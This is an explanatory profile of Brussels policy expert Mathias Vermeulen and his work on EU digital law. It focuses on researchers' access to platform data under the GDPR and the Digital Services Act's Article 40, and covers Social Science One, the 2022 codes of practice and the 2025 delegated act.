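# Mathias Vermeulen on researcher access to platform data and the enforcement of EU digital law

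## Vermeulen's career and the three EU laws he works on

Mathias Vermeulen is a Brussels-based specialist in European Union technology policy and a co-founder and director of AWO, a law firm and consultancy on data rights. Throughout his published work, he argues that the law must compel large online platforms to share data with independent researchers and that the EU's digital rules need real enforcement. *The Keys to the Kingdom*, his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, responds to the objection that European privacy law is an obstacle to such sharing. The EU has since included a duty to share data with researchers in its main law on online platforms.

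Vermeulen worked on human rights and counter-terrorism before he turned to platforms. According to LSTS's *Mathias Vermeulen*, a biography from the centre for law, science, technology and society at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), he began with internships in Geneva at the UN human rights office and the International Commission of Jurists, a lawyers' organisation. He then became the main adviser to Martin Scheinin, a law professor who was UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism from 2005 to 2011. In that role, Scheinin was an independent expert who investigated for the UN how states' security measures affected people's rights. Vermeulen held the adviser job for three years according to LSTS, but four according to EDPS's *Mathias Vermeulen*, a profile from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that oversees the EU institutions' own use of data. He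 also did research at the European University Institute in Florence and consulted for the committee that oversees Belgium's intelligence services.

From 2014 to 2019 he was digital policy adviser to Marietje Schaake, a Dutch liberal member of the European Parliament. According to LSTS, he worked on copyright reform, rules for online content, the EU's Cybersecurity Act, the digital chapters of trade agreements, and export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. While in that job he also wrote a doctorate in European privacy law at the VUB, completing it in 2017 according to CPDP's *Mathias Vermeulen*, a biography on the website of an annual Brussels conference on privacy and data protection. He remains a fellow of the university's research centre.

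Vermeulen next worked as an adviser at the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. He developed projects there to improve researchers' access to platform data, and others in which outsiders audit consumer technology with open-source tools. He had already left the Parliament when the European Commission proposed its new platform law in December 2020, so he argued for a right of data access as an outside expert and advocate, though he knew from experience how the institutions amend a draft.

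He is still at AWO, where EDPS gives his title as public policy director alongside his role as co-founder and director.

### AWO and its clients

AWO grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair of 2018, when the *Guardian* and other newspapers revealed that a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Afterwards, Luminate, a philanthropic funder, began talks with the firm's future founders. It paid for a consultant to work out a business model and then gave the firm a start-up grant. The talks began about two years before the launch, so the firm launched in 2020 at the earliest.

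In *Introducing a new data rights agency*, the funder Luminate explained how AWO differed from the litigation groups it already supported. Those groups chose cases for their value to a campaign, while AWO would offer its services directly to people who thought they had a claim and also give organisations paid advice on how to handle data well. Luminate hoped that the model would eventually support itself and that other firms could copy it.

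AWO's clients include companies, NGOs, foundations, governments and individuals, according to Legal 500's *AWO*, an entry in a directory of law firms. One client, the patients' group Just Treatment, instructed AWO to challenge NHS England in court over its policy on the scheme that lets patients opt out of some uses of their health data. The profile that AWO supplied for Chambers' *AWO* (2025), another directory, lists cases against Google, Meta, the betting company SkyBet and World Check, a database that banks use to screen customers. The firm has acted for trade unions and for Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against facial recognition. It has also helped a large browser provider develop ways of measuring advertisements' effectiveness without intruding on users' privacy, and advised the UK's data protection regulator on the risks of using machine learning to comply with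 online safety law.

Ravi Naik, a solicitor in London, leads AWO's legal practice. Vermeulen works on public policy, where AWO often works for the institutions that write the rules or brings them together with the companies that must follow them. When the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-backed network for research on disinformation, set up a working group on how platforms could lawfully give data to researchers, AWO supplied the legal advice and the logistics. EDMO listed twelve members, including employees of Facebook, Twitter and Google. Vermeulen contributed to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Access to Social Media Data for Public Interest Research* (2023), which came out of another working group in which Meta staff took part.

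AWO has also written studies for the Commission. The best known, from early 2023, concerned digital advertising and concluded that the status quo was unsustainable. Meier (2023), in *EU Report Recommends Banning Big Tech from Collecting Data for Advertising*, led with the study's most drastic suggestion. Its milder proposals included a single place where people could set their advertising preferences for every website they visit. Bertuzzi, in *EU policymakers have adtech in sight for future regulation*, pointed out that the study did not express the Commission's own views, but treated it as a sign of where the Commission might go next. He also noted that AWO representatives were interviewed for an earlier study, published by the Greens in the European Parliament in 2021, which reached similar conclusions.

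In October 2025 CCIA Europe (2025), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, wrote to Nick Botton, a senior associate at AWO, about a further advertising study then in preparation, and copied in the Commission official in charge of platform policy. The association complained that the preliminary findings focused too much on the companies covered by the EU's newest platform laws and neglected the many small businesses that depend on personalised advertising. It also doubted one of the remedies, arguing that if the law removed personal data from the automated auctions that sell advertising space, companies would exchange the data by other, perhaps less transparent means. CCIA Europe has an obvious interest in the matter, and much of the evidence it cited comes from industry-backed research. Its objection to the remedy is still serious, because how companies would respond does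 not depend on who raises the objection.

Vermeulen both analyzes EU digital law and advises parties with a stake in it. These parties, among them a union, a browser company and a regulator, want different things, but a firm that advises on digital regulation and sues under it has something to gain from more regulation and enforcement. Anyone can check his readings of a statute against its text, but his judgments about what the EU should do next call for more caution, as do those of the companies that disagree with him.

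### The General Data Protection Regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the EU's law on the use of personal data. Personal data means any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person, whom the law calls the data subject. Even without a name, an account number or a record of which posts someone clicked on is personal data if it can be traced back to that person. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data. *Fulfilling data access obligations*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, explains that a platform is the controller when it decides what to do with its users' data, and that users can demand a copy of what it holds about them.

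A controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, and Article 6 of the GDPR lists the only six. The person may have consented, or the use may be necessary to perform a contract with that person, comply with a legal obligation, protect someone's life, or carry out a public task. The sixth basis, "legitimate interests", covers uses that the controller or someone else has good reason to want, provided that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that reason. Sharing data also counts as a use, so a platform needs a legal basis to give a researcher a file of users' posts, and the university that receives the file will usually become a controller with duties of its own. If a law requires the platform to hand over the file, the platform can rely on that legal obligation, which is one reason the difference between a voluntary promise and a binding duty matters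 so much in Vermeulen's work.

AWO's best-known case applies the same concepts to advertising. Tanya O'Carroll, a human rights campaigner, noticed that Facebook was showing her advertisements about pregnancy before she had privately told people she was pregnant. Naik's team brought a claim for her in London against Meta, Facebook's owner, under the British version of the GDPR. The claim relied on Article 21, which lets people object to the use of their data for direct marketing and requires the controller to stop when they do. According to Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2025), Meta argued that its targeted advertising was not direct marketing because it aimed advertisements at groups of at least 100 users, not at individuals. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, intervened in the case, and a spokesperson confirmed in the ICO's *Statement on O'Carroll vs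 Meta* (2025) that it considers targeted online advertising to be direct marketing.

The parties settled on 21 March 2025, just before the trial, and Meta agreed to stop using O'Carroll's data to target advertisements at her. Naik told the Law Gazette that she got almost everything she had asked for. But a settlement sets no precedent, and Meta still rejects her reading of the law. Naik expected the regulator's intervention to matter more than the settlement, because anyone whom Meta refuses can now complain to the ICO for free and has good reason to expect its support. Legal 500 also lists the ICO among AWO's key clients, although the advice AWO describes in its own profile was about online safety, not advertising.

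### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms, and the largest platforms have the heaviest duties. A very large online platform is one with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Search engines of that size have the same duties. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* gives a figure of 23 services for the second round of audits, which covers 2024 and 2025.

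These companies go through a yearly cycle that begins with a risk assessment. Under Article 34, each company must look for systemic risks, meaning harms to society that arise from the design or use of its service. The article names four groups: the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression; damage to elections, public debate and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must consider how its recommendation software, content moderation, advertising and other systems contribute to these risks. It must also repeat the assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them.

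Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it has found. It might change how it recommends videos, for instance, or alter its design to protect children. The company largely chooses which measures to take. Once a year an independent auditor, whom the company pays, checks whether it has met its obligations. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. It must publish the assessment, the measures and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report, though it may remove confidential information first.

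The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national DSA regulators, published its second report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks in July 2026, in cooperation with the Commission. It gave particular attention to the protection of minors.

An evident weakness of this cycle is that the company writes the assessment, picks the remedy, hires the auditor and holds nearly all the evidence about what happens on its service. Outsiders have little evidence with which to check a platform's account of, say, its effect on an election. Article 40 of the DSA, which covers researchers' access to data, is meant to fill that gap, and it is the provision most closely associated with Vermeulen.

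### The AI Act

The AI Act, the newest of the three laws, has been in force since 1 August 2024. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), divides the law's subject matter into AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A system is a finished product or tool, such as software that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can perform many tasks and be built into many different systems.

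For AI systems, the Act's duties depend on how the system is used. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring and the manipulation of human behaviour, according to *Zooming in on AI*, a series on the Act by the law firm A&O Shearman. It permits high-risk systems, such as those used in health, employment or law enforcement, only on strict conditions, including risk management, good-quality data and human oversight. Some other systems carry only a duty of openness. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explained that new rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, should help people recognise when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at synthetic content. The Act places no special duties on most everyday software that uses AI, such as spam filters.

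Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they built the model, publish a summary of the material they trained it on and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act calls these models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

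In the DSA, "systemic risk" refers to the effects on society of a service with a huge audience, while in the AI Act the risk comes from a model's capabilities and can exist before the model has many users. The AI Act also has no equivalent of the DSA's Article 40, so it gives independent researchers no right to demand data from the developer of a general-purpose model.

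## The 2020 and 2021 argument that privacy law does not bar data sharing

Vermeulen posted the first draft of *The Keys to the Kingdom* on 27 November 2020, and the Knight Institute published a revised version in July 2021. On 15 December 2020, the Commission proposed the DSA, which included an article on researchers' access to data. The draft had called for a duty to provide such access, but it came out only 18 days earlier and is very unlikely to have influenced the proposal. Vermeulen's former employer, the Mozilla Foundation, funded the research together with Reset, a group that campaigns on digital threats to democracy.

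The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had disputed the platforms' reading of the GDPR before Vermeulen did. In June 2020 it published a study arguing that the law need not stop research access and pointing to the health sector as a model. Vermeulen accepts that conclusion in his essay but finds it insufficient. He thinks the GDPR already allows platforms to share personal data with researchers, but on terms that leave the platforms in charge, so the EU should oblige them to share it.

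### Three kinds of platform data

Much of the data a platform holds is not about identifiable people, so the GDPR does not apply to it. This includes most data on the platform's internal experiments, the targeting options it sells to advertisers, viewing figures and the factors that determine its recommendations. Researchers could use this data to study whether a platform's design spreads disinformation and whether its countermeasures work. Facebook's outside fact-checkers, for instance, did not know how far their work reduced the spread of false stories.

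Personal data, such as account details and IP addresses, would help researchers find out who shares false stories, why they do it and whether they believe them. Special category data reveals details such as a person's political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. Researchers could use it to test whether disinformation exploits political, racial or religious prejudice, but the GDPR prohibits its use unless a specific exception applies. Privacy law cannot explain why a platform withholds non-personal data, although the wish to protect trade secrets might.

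Vermeulen also wants researchers to be able to trace organised campaigns to the states or groups behind them, but even privileged access may not be enough. Camille François, a disinformation researcher, examined non-public platform data for the US Senate's inquiry into Russian activity around the 2016 election, and after seven months she still reported "critical data blind spots".

Vermeulen argues that independent evidence matters because platforms respond to publicity. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, an internal Facebook report found that 64% of people who joined an extremist group did so because the site had recommended it, and he writes that the company did nothing. When the news site The Markup revealed that advertisers could target people interested in "pseudoscience", Facebook removed the option. These two cases only weakly support a general rule, since deleting an advertising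 category costs a company far less than redesigning its recommendations.

### How voluntary sharing failed

The Commission had hoped that the 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation would commit platforms to giving academics access to data. But in the final text, the signatories promised to share privacy-protected datasets only "if relevant and possible". In practice, they mostly shared archives of political advertisements. Facebook let researchers search its archive through an API, an interface that lets software request data in bulk. Vermeulen quotes a *New York Times* report on researchers who tried to track advertising before the May 2019 European elections. They could download what they needed on only two days in six weeks.

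Mozilla's *Data Collection Log* (2019) records the faults day by day. Users had to search by keyword rather than request every political advertisement, and in a third of cases the system failed to return an advertisement that contained the keyword. On 4 May a single search of the whole EU produced 6,449 advertisements, while separate searches of the 28 member states produced 130,936. Every attempt to refresh the full collection failed from 18 May until the last day of voting, and Facebook later said it would not fix the bug responsible.

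The log shows somewhat better results than the two-day figure suggests, since downloads finished without an error on nine days between 21 April and 2 May, though the team could not tell whether they were complete. Mozilla also helped pay for Vermeulen's essay, but its log is detailed enough for others to check, and he notes that a French government study confirmed the findings. From 11 May, the same team downloaded Google's archive without technical trouble on every day but one, so poor engineering at Facebook explains these failures better than the GDPR does.

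Facebook did invoke the GDPR to explain another gap in its archive, which did not show how advertisers had chosen their audiences. The company told critics in private that publishing this information would breach the law. Researchers at New York University then collected the targeting data themselves, through a browser extension that volunteers installed. Facebook demanded in a letter that the researchers shut down the extension and delete the data they had collected.

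#### Social Science One

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One with Facebook in 2018. Academics would choose which researchers received data, and Facebook would have no right to approve their findings before publication. Social Science One's *Public Launch* promised about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data on almost every public link Facebook users had clicked. A year later, *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019) reported that the 83 scholars with funded projects had received only part of the promised data. The funders recommended winding the project down if the rest did not arrive by 30 September.

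By Vermeulen's account, researchers got 7 gigabytes of data that September, covering 32 million "misinformation" URLs. His description of the contents is too narrow. According to Social Science One, the dataset covered all links that users had shared publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and February 2019, whether or not they led to false stories. It still lacked basic information, such as how often people had shared a link privately with friends. In December the project's European advisers and its two chairs called the situation "untenable". Social Science One asked Facebook, Google and Twitter to put in writing any legal barriers they believed they faced in sharing data.

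A much larger release followed in February 2020, though Vermeulen does not mention its size. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily announced a dataset of more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links, including figures on who had seen them, which no internet company had given to academics before. The work took twenty months instead of the two they had expected. The project is therefore better evidence that voluntary sharing is slow and depends on the company's legal views than that it produces almost nothing.

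Those views also affected the quality of the data. Facebook sometimes maintained that the GDPR and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission barred researchers from analysing data about individuals, even after the company had removed identifying details or combined people into groups. King and Persily disagreed, but accepted a compromise called differential privacy, in which Facebook withheld some values and added random noise to others so that nobody could learn about any one person from the dataset. This made results less certain and some questions about small groups impossible to answer. Vermeulen considers the loss significant. King and Persily were less concerned. They compared it in most cases to working with a large sample instead of the full data, provided that researchers used the statistical corrections the two had developed.

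In September 2021, after the essay appeared, Facebook admitted that it had left roughly half of its American users out of the dataset because it could not detect their political leanings. In a 2022 addendum to their study of the dataset, Allen and colleagues found that the correction reduced the estimated share of clicks that went to fake news from 10% to 7%. The mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was, so self-interest does not explain it. A legal duty to share data would not prevent such errors, and Social Science One's advisers had asked for independent auditors to verify what platforms supplied.

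### Consent, legitimate interest and legal obligation

Of the GDPR's six legal bases, Vermeulen considers three that a platform could use to share personal data.

A platform could ask its users for consent, but consent must be free and informed, so a clause in non-negotiable terms of service would probably not count. Researchers who work with large datasets often settle on their questions only after a platform has collected the data, which makes it hard to describe a study to users in advance. Users can also withdraw consent at any time, even in the middle of a project. Even valid consent would damage much of the research, because users who opt in may differ from those who do not, and may behave differently once they know that someone is watching.

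The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, has since offered some help with the legal part of this problem. Its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft published for consultation in April, would let people consent to a whole area of research if the researchers add further safeguards, but the sample would still be skewed.

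A platform that relies on legitimate interest does not have to ask each user for consent. In a 2017 case, the EU's Court of Justice set out a three-part test: the interest must be legitimate, the use of the data must be necessary to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Scientific research easily meets the first condition. For the other two, the platform would have to know what the researchers want to find out, judge whether their method really needs the data, and examine how they would protect it. The company would then decide whether a study of its own conduct could go ahead, and it could reject a topic it disliked. According to the EDPB draft, companies can often give scientific research significant weight in this test, which makes it easier for a willing platform to share data but does not stop an unwilling one from refusing.

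A company with a legal obligation to share data no longer makes that decision. Under Article 31 of the Commission's proposal, which became Article 40 of the DSA, a platform would receive a reasoned request from the Commission or the Digital Services Coordinator in its home country. It would then have to give the data to vetted researchers studying systemic risks.

Vermeulen concedes that both sides have valid arguments about privacy law, but his case for a binding duty to share data does not depend on proving the platforms wrong. He writes that "the fact that it requires an argument is in itself a barrier". A duty would also change the platforms' incentives. A company that shares data voluntarily risks a privacy fine and embarrassing findings, while one that refuses risks very little. Under the proposed DSA, a platform could be fined up to 6% of its annual turnover for breaches.

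#### The GDPR's exemptions for research

Besides requiring a legal basis, the GDPR limits how much data an organisation may use, for what purpose and for how long, but it relaxes several of its rules for scientific research. It presumes that research is compatible with the platform's original purpose for collecting the data. It allows limits on some individual rights, such as the right to see one's data, and exempts platforms from giving users certain information. It may also permit the use of special category data. In return, those who handle the data must protect the people it describes, for example by replacing names with codes.

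The essay says too little about special category data. According to the EDPB draft, EU or national law can authorise its use if that law also provides specific safeguards. Without such a law, researchers can ask for explicit consent or sometimes use information that people have plainly made public themselves. Vermeulen does not examine whether the proposed DSA article would count as an authorising law, so his preferred solution leaves unresolved whether the article would permit the use of the most sensitive data. The duty to share also covers only the platform's use of the data, not the university's.

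### His objections to the Commission's draft

The draft article limited access to researchers affiliated with academic institutions. Vermeulen accepts that the GDPR favours scientific research, but points out that people outside universities do it too. The European Data Protection Supervisor had likewise written that charities, government bodies and even commercial companies can carry out scientific research if they follow the methods and ethical standards of their field and aim to add to society's knowledge (EDPS, 2020).

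He also objected to an exception that would have let a platform ask the regulator to amend a request if it thought access would seriously weaken the security of its service or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. Vermeulen compared this with the draft's treatment of auditors, who were to receive all the data they needed and keep it confidential. If researchers must meet the same standard before they are approved, he argued, a platform should not be able to cite trade secrets to refuse them access. The comparison is not exact, because auditors work under contract to the company and researchers work in order to publish. However, confidentiality rules can control what researchers publish, which restricts them less than withholding the data altogether.

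In *Researcher Access to Platform Data*, Vermeulen later examined the final rules.

### A code of conduct under the GDPR

From the first draft onwards, Vermeulen paired the binding duty with a code of conduct under Article 40 of the GDPR, which is unrelated to Article 40 of the DSA. The duty would not help researchers who approach a platform outside the DSA's procedure, and neither law explains in practical terms how to share platform data safely.

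Bodies that represent the people who use the data would write the code. These could be academic associations, platform trade associations, or both together. They would submit the code to a national data protection authority for approval. If it covered several member states, that authority would refer it to the EDPB, and the Commission could then give it general validity throughout the EU.

The GDPR also requires a monitoring body that can carry out unannounced audits, handle complaints and penalise members who break the rules. Vermeulen suggests that this body could be part of a larger independent institution between platforms and researchers. This institution could run a secure environment for the data, check its accuracy and rule on platforms' requests for confidentiality. He cites a French centre that already provides secure access to confidential data for research, and a Belgian law that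 allows for trusted intermediaries.

He wanted the code to settle five matters. The first was who counts as a researcher, because platforms say they should not have to decide this. The code should also specify the safeguards a research team needs before it receives data. If platforms set these conditions themselves, they would judge how much data a research question requires, and the research would be less independent.

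For platforms, it was unclear what counted as anonymisation. Guidance from 2014 described it in one place as "irreversible" and in another as making identification "reasonably impossible", a lower standard. The other two unclear points were what platforms must tell users about research with their data, and how users can exercise their rights when research rules differ between member states.

European regulators have since taken up much of this list. The EDPB draft of April 2026 gives six factors for recognising genuine scientific research, describes suitable safeguards, and explains what people must be told and when researchers may refuse to erase their data. A second draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), followed in July. According to *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), a summary by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, the second draft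 requires the likelihood of identifying someone to be insignificant, but it need not be zero. The drafts support Vermeulen's view that the law needed clarifying, but they do not remove the differences between countries, because the GDPR leaves room for national rules on research.

Platforms supported the idea of a code. In *Submitting Comments on Data Sharing for Social Science Research* (2020), Facebook said that the GDPR had made sharing harder and that a code would bring clearer guidance. Unlike a legal duty, a code would not oblige Facebook to share anything. EDMO's *Report of the European Digital Media Observatory's Working Group* (2022) set out a draft code. Vermeulen's firm, AWO, gave legal advice on the draft, which helped carry out one of his recommendations.

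### Legal caution, re-identification and the regulator's role

Some critics thought Vermeulen and others took the platforms' privacy concerns too seriously. The EDPS wrote that the platforms' reluctance to share data seemed to come less from data protection concerns than from the lack of any business reason to be open. Verfassungsblog's *The Sorrows of Scraping for Science* (2020), an article by three researchers on platform law, observed that platforms have an incentive to exaggerate the obstacle privacy law poses, whereas Vermeulen treated it mainly as legal uncertainty.

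There is also reason to think that the platforms' caution was partly sincere. King and Persily, who had argued with Facebook about the law for more than a year, remarked that Facebook, not they, had paid a five-billion-dollar fine after Cambridge Analytica. They too concluded that the authorities should define what platforms may safely share and even make sharing compulsory. Vermeulen's proposal works whether a company fears the GDPR or uses it as a pretext, because it gives the company legal protection for sharing data and removes the GDPR as an excuse for refusing.

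In *Researching with Data Rights*, Ausloos and Veale (2020) proposed a way for researchers to get data without new law or the platforms' discretion. Anyone can use the GDPR to demand their own data from a company, so researchers could ask volunteers to do this and share what they receive. The method gives a detailed view of individuals but may miss the overall picture, and relying on volunteers creates the same sampling problem as relying on consent. It cannot replace data about the service as a whole, which only the platform can supply.

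The risk of re-identification is harder to answer. Someone who combines a dataset with other information may be able to identify people in supposedly anonymous records, and those people could face harassment or fraud. Vermeulen acknowledges these dangers and proposes vetting researchers, requiring them to keep the data secure and, where possible, having them work in a protected environment run by an independent body. Adding noise to the data, as Facebook did, offers individuals stronger protection, but it can hide the small groups that researchers may most need to study.

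A university post is weak evidence that someone can be trusted with such data. As the EDPS noted, Cambridge Analytica's targeting techniques originated in the work of academics at Cambridge University. This supports Vermeulen's view that legal access should depend on more than academic affiliation, but it also means his scheme depends heavily on how well someone checks each project's safeguards.

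Under the DSA, much of that checking falls to a regulator. With a legal duty in place, the platform does not have to decide whether a study is worthwhile, but someone must still decide whether the request is proportionate, whether the researchers need personal data and whether they can protect it. Vermeulen recognises that the duty is only a first step, and the Commission's draft left the detailed conditions to a later delegated act. Moving these decisions from a company with a stake in the outcome to a public authority is an improvement, but it makes access depend on that authority's speed and expertise. The authority is usually the Irish regulator, since many large platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland. The essay notes that the vetting process was unclear, but it does not consider what researchers could do if the regulator proved slow or overcautious.

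## How researcher access became law and how it has worked, 2021 to 2026

The European Parliament and the member states' governments rewrote the DSA's article on researcher access between the Commission's proposal in December 2020 and the law's adoption in October 2022. Their changes met several of Vermeulen's objections. The draft had limited access to researchers at academic institutions, but Article 40 of the final law extends it to anyone affiliated with a research organisation as defined in EU copyright law, including non-academic institutes and civil society groups that do scientific research in the public interest.

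The negotiators kept the exception for trade secrets but narrowed it. Members of the Parliament had feared that companies would use it as a blanket excuse, so the law's preamble states that commercial interests "should not lead to a refusal" of data that a study needs. A preamble guides how courts read a law but imposes no duties, so the effect of this sentence depends on the regulator who applies it. In paragraph 12 of the article, the negotiators also added a separate route to data that is already public on a platform. People in the field called it the "CrowdTangle provision", after a Meta tool that showed researchers and journalists which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram.

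Vermeulen explained the new rules in his September 2022 commentary in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*. As in his essay, he stressed that companies would no longer decide who received data. He saw researchers as pathfinders, who spot risks that a company's own assessment missed, and as quasi-auditors, who check whether its countermeasures work.

### A request for YouTube's data, step by step

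One of Vermeulen's sample research questions is how far YouTube's recommendation algorithms amplify COVID-19 misinformation. It qualifies under the DSA because damage to public health is a systemic risk. View counts are public, but only YouTube has data on how many views came from recommendations, so researchers would have to request non-public data.

The team first applies to the Digital Services Coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. For YouTube that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The researchers must disclose who funds them and show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. They must also explain why they need this data, suggest a format and a delivery date, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

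In the second step, the Irish regulator approves or rejects the application. A team in Belgium could also apply to the Belgian regulator, which would send the Irish regulator an opinion but would not make the decision. If the Irish regulator approves the application, it sends YouTube a reasoned request for the data as the third step.

In the fourth step, YouTube has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend the request. It can ask only if it has no access to the data, or if the exception for security and confidential information applies. It must also propose another way of providing the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. YouTube might argue, for instance, that raw recommendation records would expose how its ranking system works, and offer summary figures instead. In the fifth step, the regulator has 15 days to accept or reject the proposal. It would have to judge whether summary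 figures could still answer the question, and Vermeulen suspected that a regulator might need outside help with this.

The regulator's request sets a "reasonable period" for handing over the data, according to the text of Article 40 quoted in *Navigating the DSA Delegated Act on Data Access*, a Commission presentation (Vinagre, 2025). Neither 15-day limit is a deadline for this step.

Vermeulen's account of the five steps matches the final law, but he was wrong to say that the researchers who receive public data from companies must be vetted. No regulator vets the people who use the public data route, and they do not have to belong to a research organisation. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues write in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (2025)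 that these researchers apply directly to the platform, which decides whether they meet the conditions. Vermeulen's central claim, that companies lose the power to choose who receives data, therefore holds only for non-public data.

He also thought that researchers outside the EU would probably need a European colleague as main applicant, or a visiting post at a European university. But Seiling and colleagues have since pointed out that Article 40 does not restrict where researchers live or work, as long as they study risks within the EU.

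### The Code of Practice and the Observatory's draft code

Under the DSA, platforms share non-public data only when a regulator asks. In the strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation of 2022, companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter promised to give continuous access to anonymised or plainly public data for any research on disinformation, without waiting for a regulator to ask. They also promised to take no hostile action against people who did such research in good faith. The code was voluntary, but a regulator could count compliance as a way of reducing risk under the DSA. Vermeulen thought this link made the code stronger than its 2018 predecessor, which was purely self-regulatory. He also observed that the companies had refused to commit to anything beyond what the DSA would require of them. The EU brought the code under the DSA in 2025.

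Companies could easily abandon such promises, as Twitter soon did. After Elon Musk bought it, the company left the code, began charging researchers for data they had received free, and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had used software to copy data from its site. In *Can we fix access to platform data?*, Windwehr and Selinger (2024) discussed this alongside Reddit's similar restrictions and Meta's decision to close CrowdTangle, and concluded that researchers still depended entirely on the platforms' choices.

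The third initiative in Vermeulen's commentary was the draft code of conduct under the GDPR that the European Digital Media Observatory's working group published in May 2022. He disclosed that AWO had drafted the text based on the group's guidance, a larger role than giving legal advice. He had also advised the Commission, members of the Parliament and European governments on all three initiatives, so he was partly assessing his own work when he judged them favourably.

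The draft code's main legal conclusion is that platforms can share personal data with researchers, even sensitive data, if both sides adopt specific safeguards. To decide which safeguards a project needs, researchers rate it from low to high risk on two scales: how private the people concerned could reasonably expect their data to remain, and how badly the research could affect their rights, including through misuse of the data or the results. The two scales form four quadrants, and the code lists required and recommended safeguards for each. A politician's public posts about a budget would probably score low on both scales, while private messages about an illness would probably score high on both. An ordinary user's public post about their religion might score low on expected privacy but high on possible harm, so the code does not rely on a simple division between public and private data.

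Under this scheme, a platform would still have had to judge a research team's safeguards before signing a contract with its university. The working group unanimously proposed that an independent body do this instead. It would certify research proposals and could also check that the platforms' datasets and documentation met the code's standards. Vermeulen argued that the body would particularly help small universities, which cannot easily afford such reviews themselves. The companies had promised in the Code of Practice to help pay for it, and he thought it "very likely" to exist within 18 months.

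Neither proposal has been put into practice. Regulators vet applications for non-public data and platforms vet applications for public data, so no independent body has taken over the task. In September 2025 Seiling and colleagues wrote that codes of conduct between platforms and research organisations still had to be developed. A year later, the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) called for data protection authorities to be involved in drawing up codes under the DSA, which would at least align the two laws more closely.

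### The delegated act

The DSA left the details of vetting to a delegated act. Vermeulen expected it within 18 months of his commentary, but it took almost three years. The Commission asked for evidence in April 2023 and published a draft on 29 October 2024. In *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40*, published that day, Vermeulen (2024) welcomed the draft as a groundbreaking development for transparency and called Article 40 the first rule of its kind in the world. After receiving 109 responses, the Commission adopted a revised text on 2 July 2025, and it took effect on 29 October 2025.

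The act settled several questions that Vermeulen had left open in 2022. One was whether researchers would have to be vetted before they could request data. They now submit a single application for each project and each platform through a central online portal, and the regulator considers the team and its request together. The regulator has 80 working days to send the platform a request or explain why it will not, though it can take longer if it gives reasons. A platform that disagrees with the regulator about an amendment can ask for mediation, which adds a possible stage after the fifth step in Vermeulen's account.

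Researchers must specify the data they want, but only the platform knows what it holds. The act therefore requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data. It also gives examples of what researchers can request, including the data behind personalised recommendations, records of what individual users saw, and the results of tests on new features. Depending on how sensitive the data is, researchers may receive a copy or have to analyse it in a secure environment.

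The Commission's draft would have made applicants explain why they could not do the research with data from other sources. The final act dropped this requirement, but the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, still tells researchers in its online guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, to assess first whether public data would be enough. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that the act does not cover the public data route. Vermeulen had hoped for more detail on that route, and without it platforms remained free to design their own procedures.

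### Public data since February 2024

Since February 2024, the "CrowdTangle provision" has required platforms to give researchers public data. Meta closed CrowdTangle that August and replaced it with a new tool, the Meta Content Library. By then, the Commission had asked 17 platforms how they were complying, according to interface, a Berlin think tank.

Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Post-API Age*, collected 180 survey responses and interviewed 19 researchers, and found widespread frustration. Many researchers had never applied, because they did not know about the platforms' programmes, objected to the application process or policies, or had no use for the data on offer. Application forms vary widely. Seiling and colleagues counted 8 questions on Snap's form and 55 on Meta's, which also asks for the applicant's phone number and date of birth. Some researchers reported that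 platforms had rejected them for living outside the EU. Others had long exchanges in which the platform repeatedly asked them to narrow their research.

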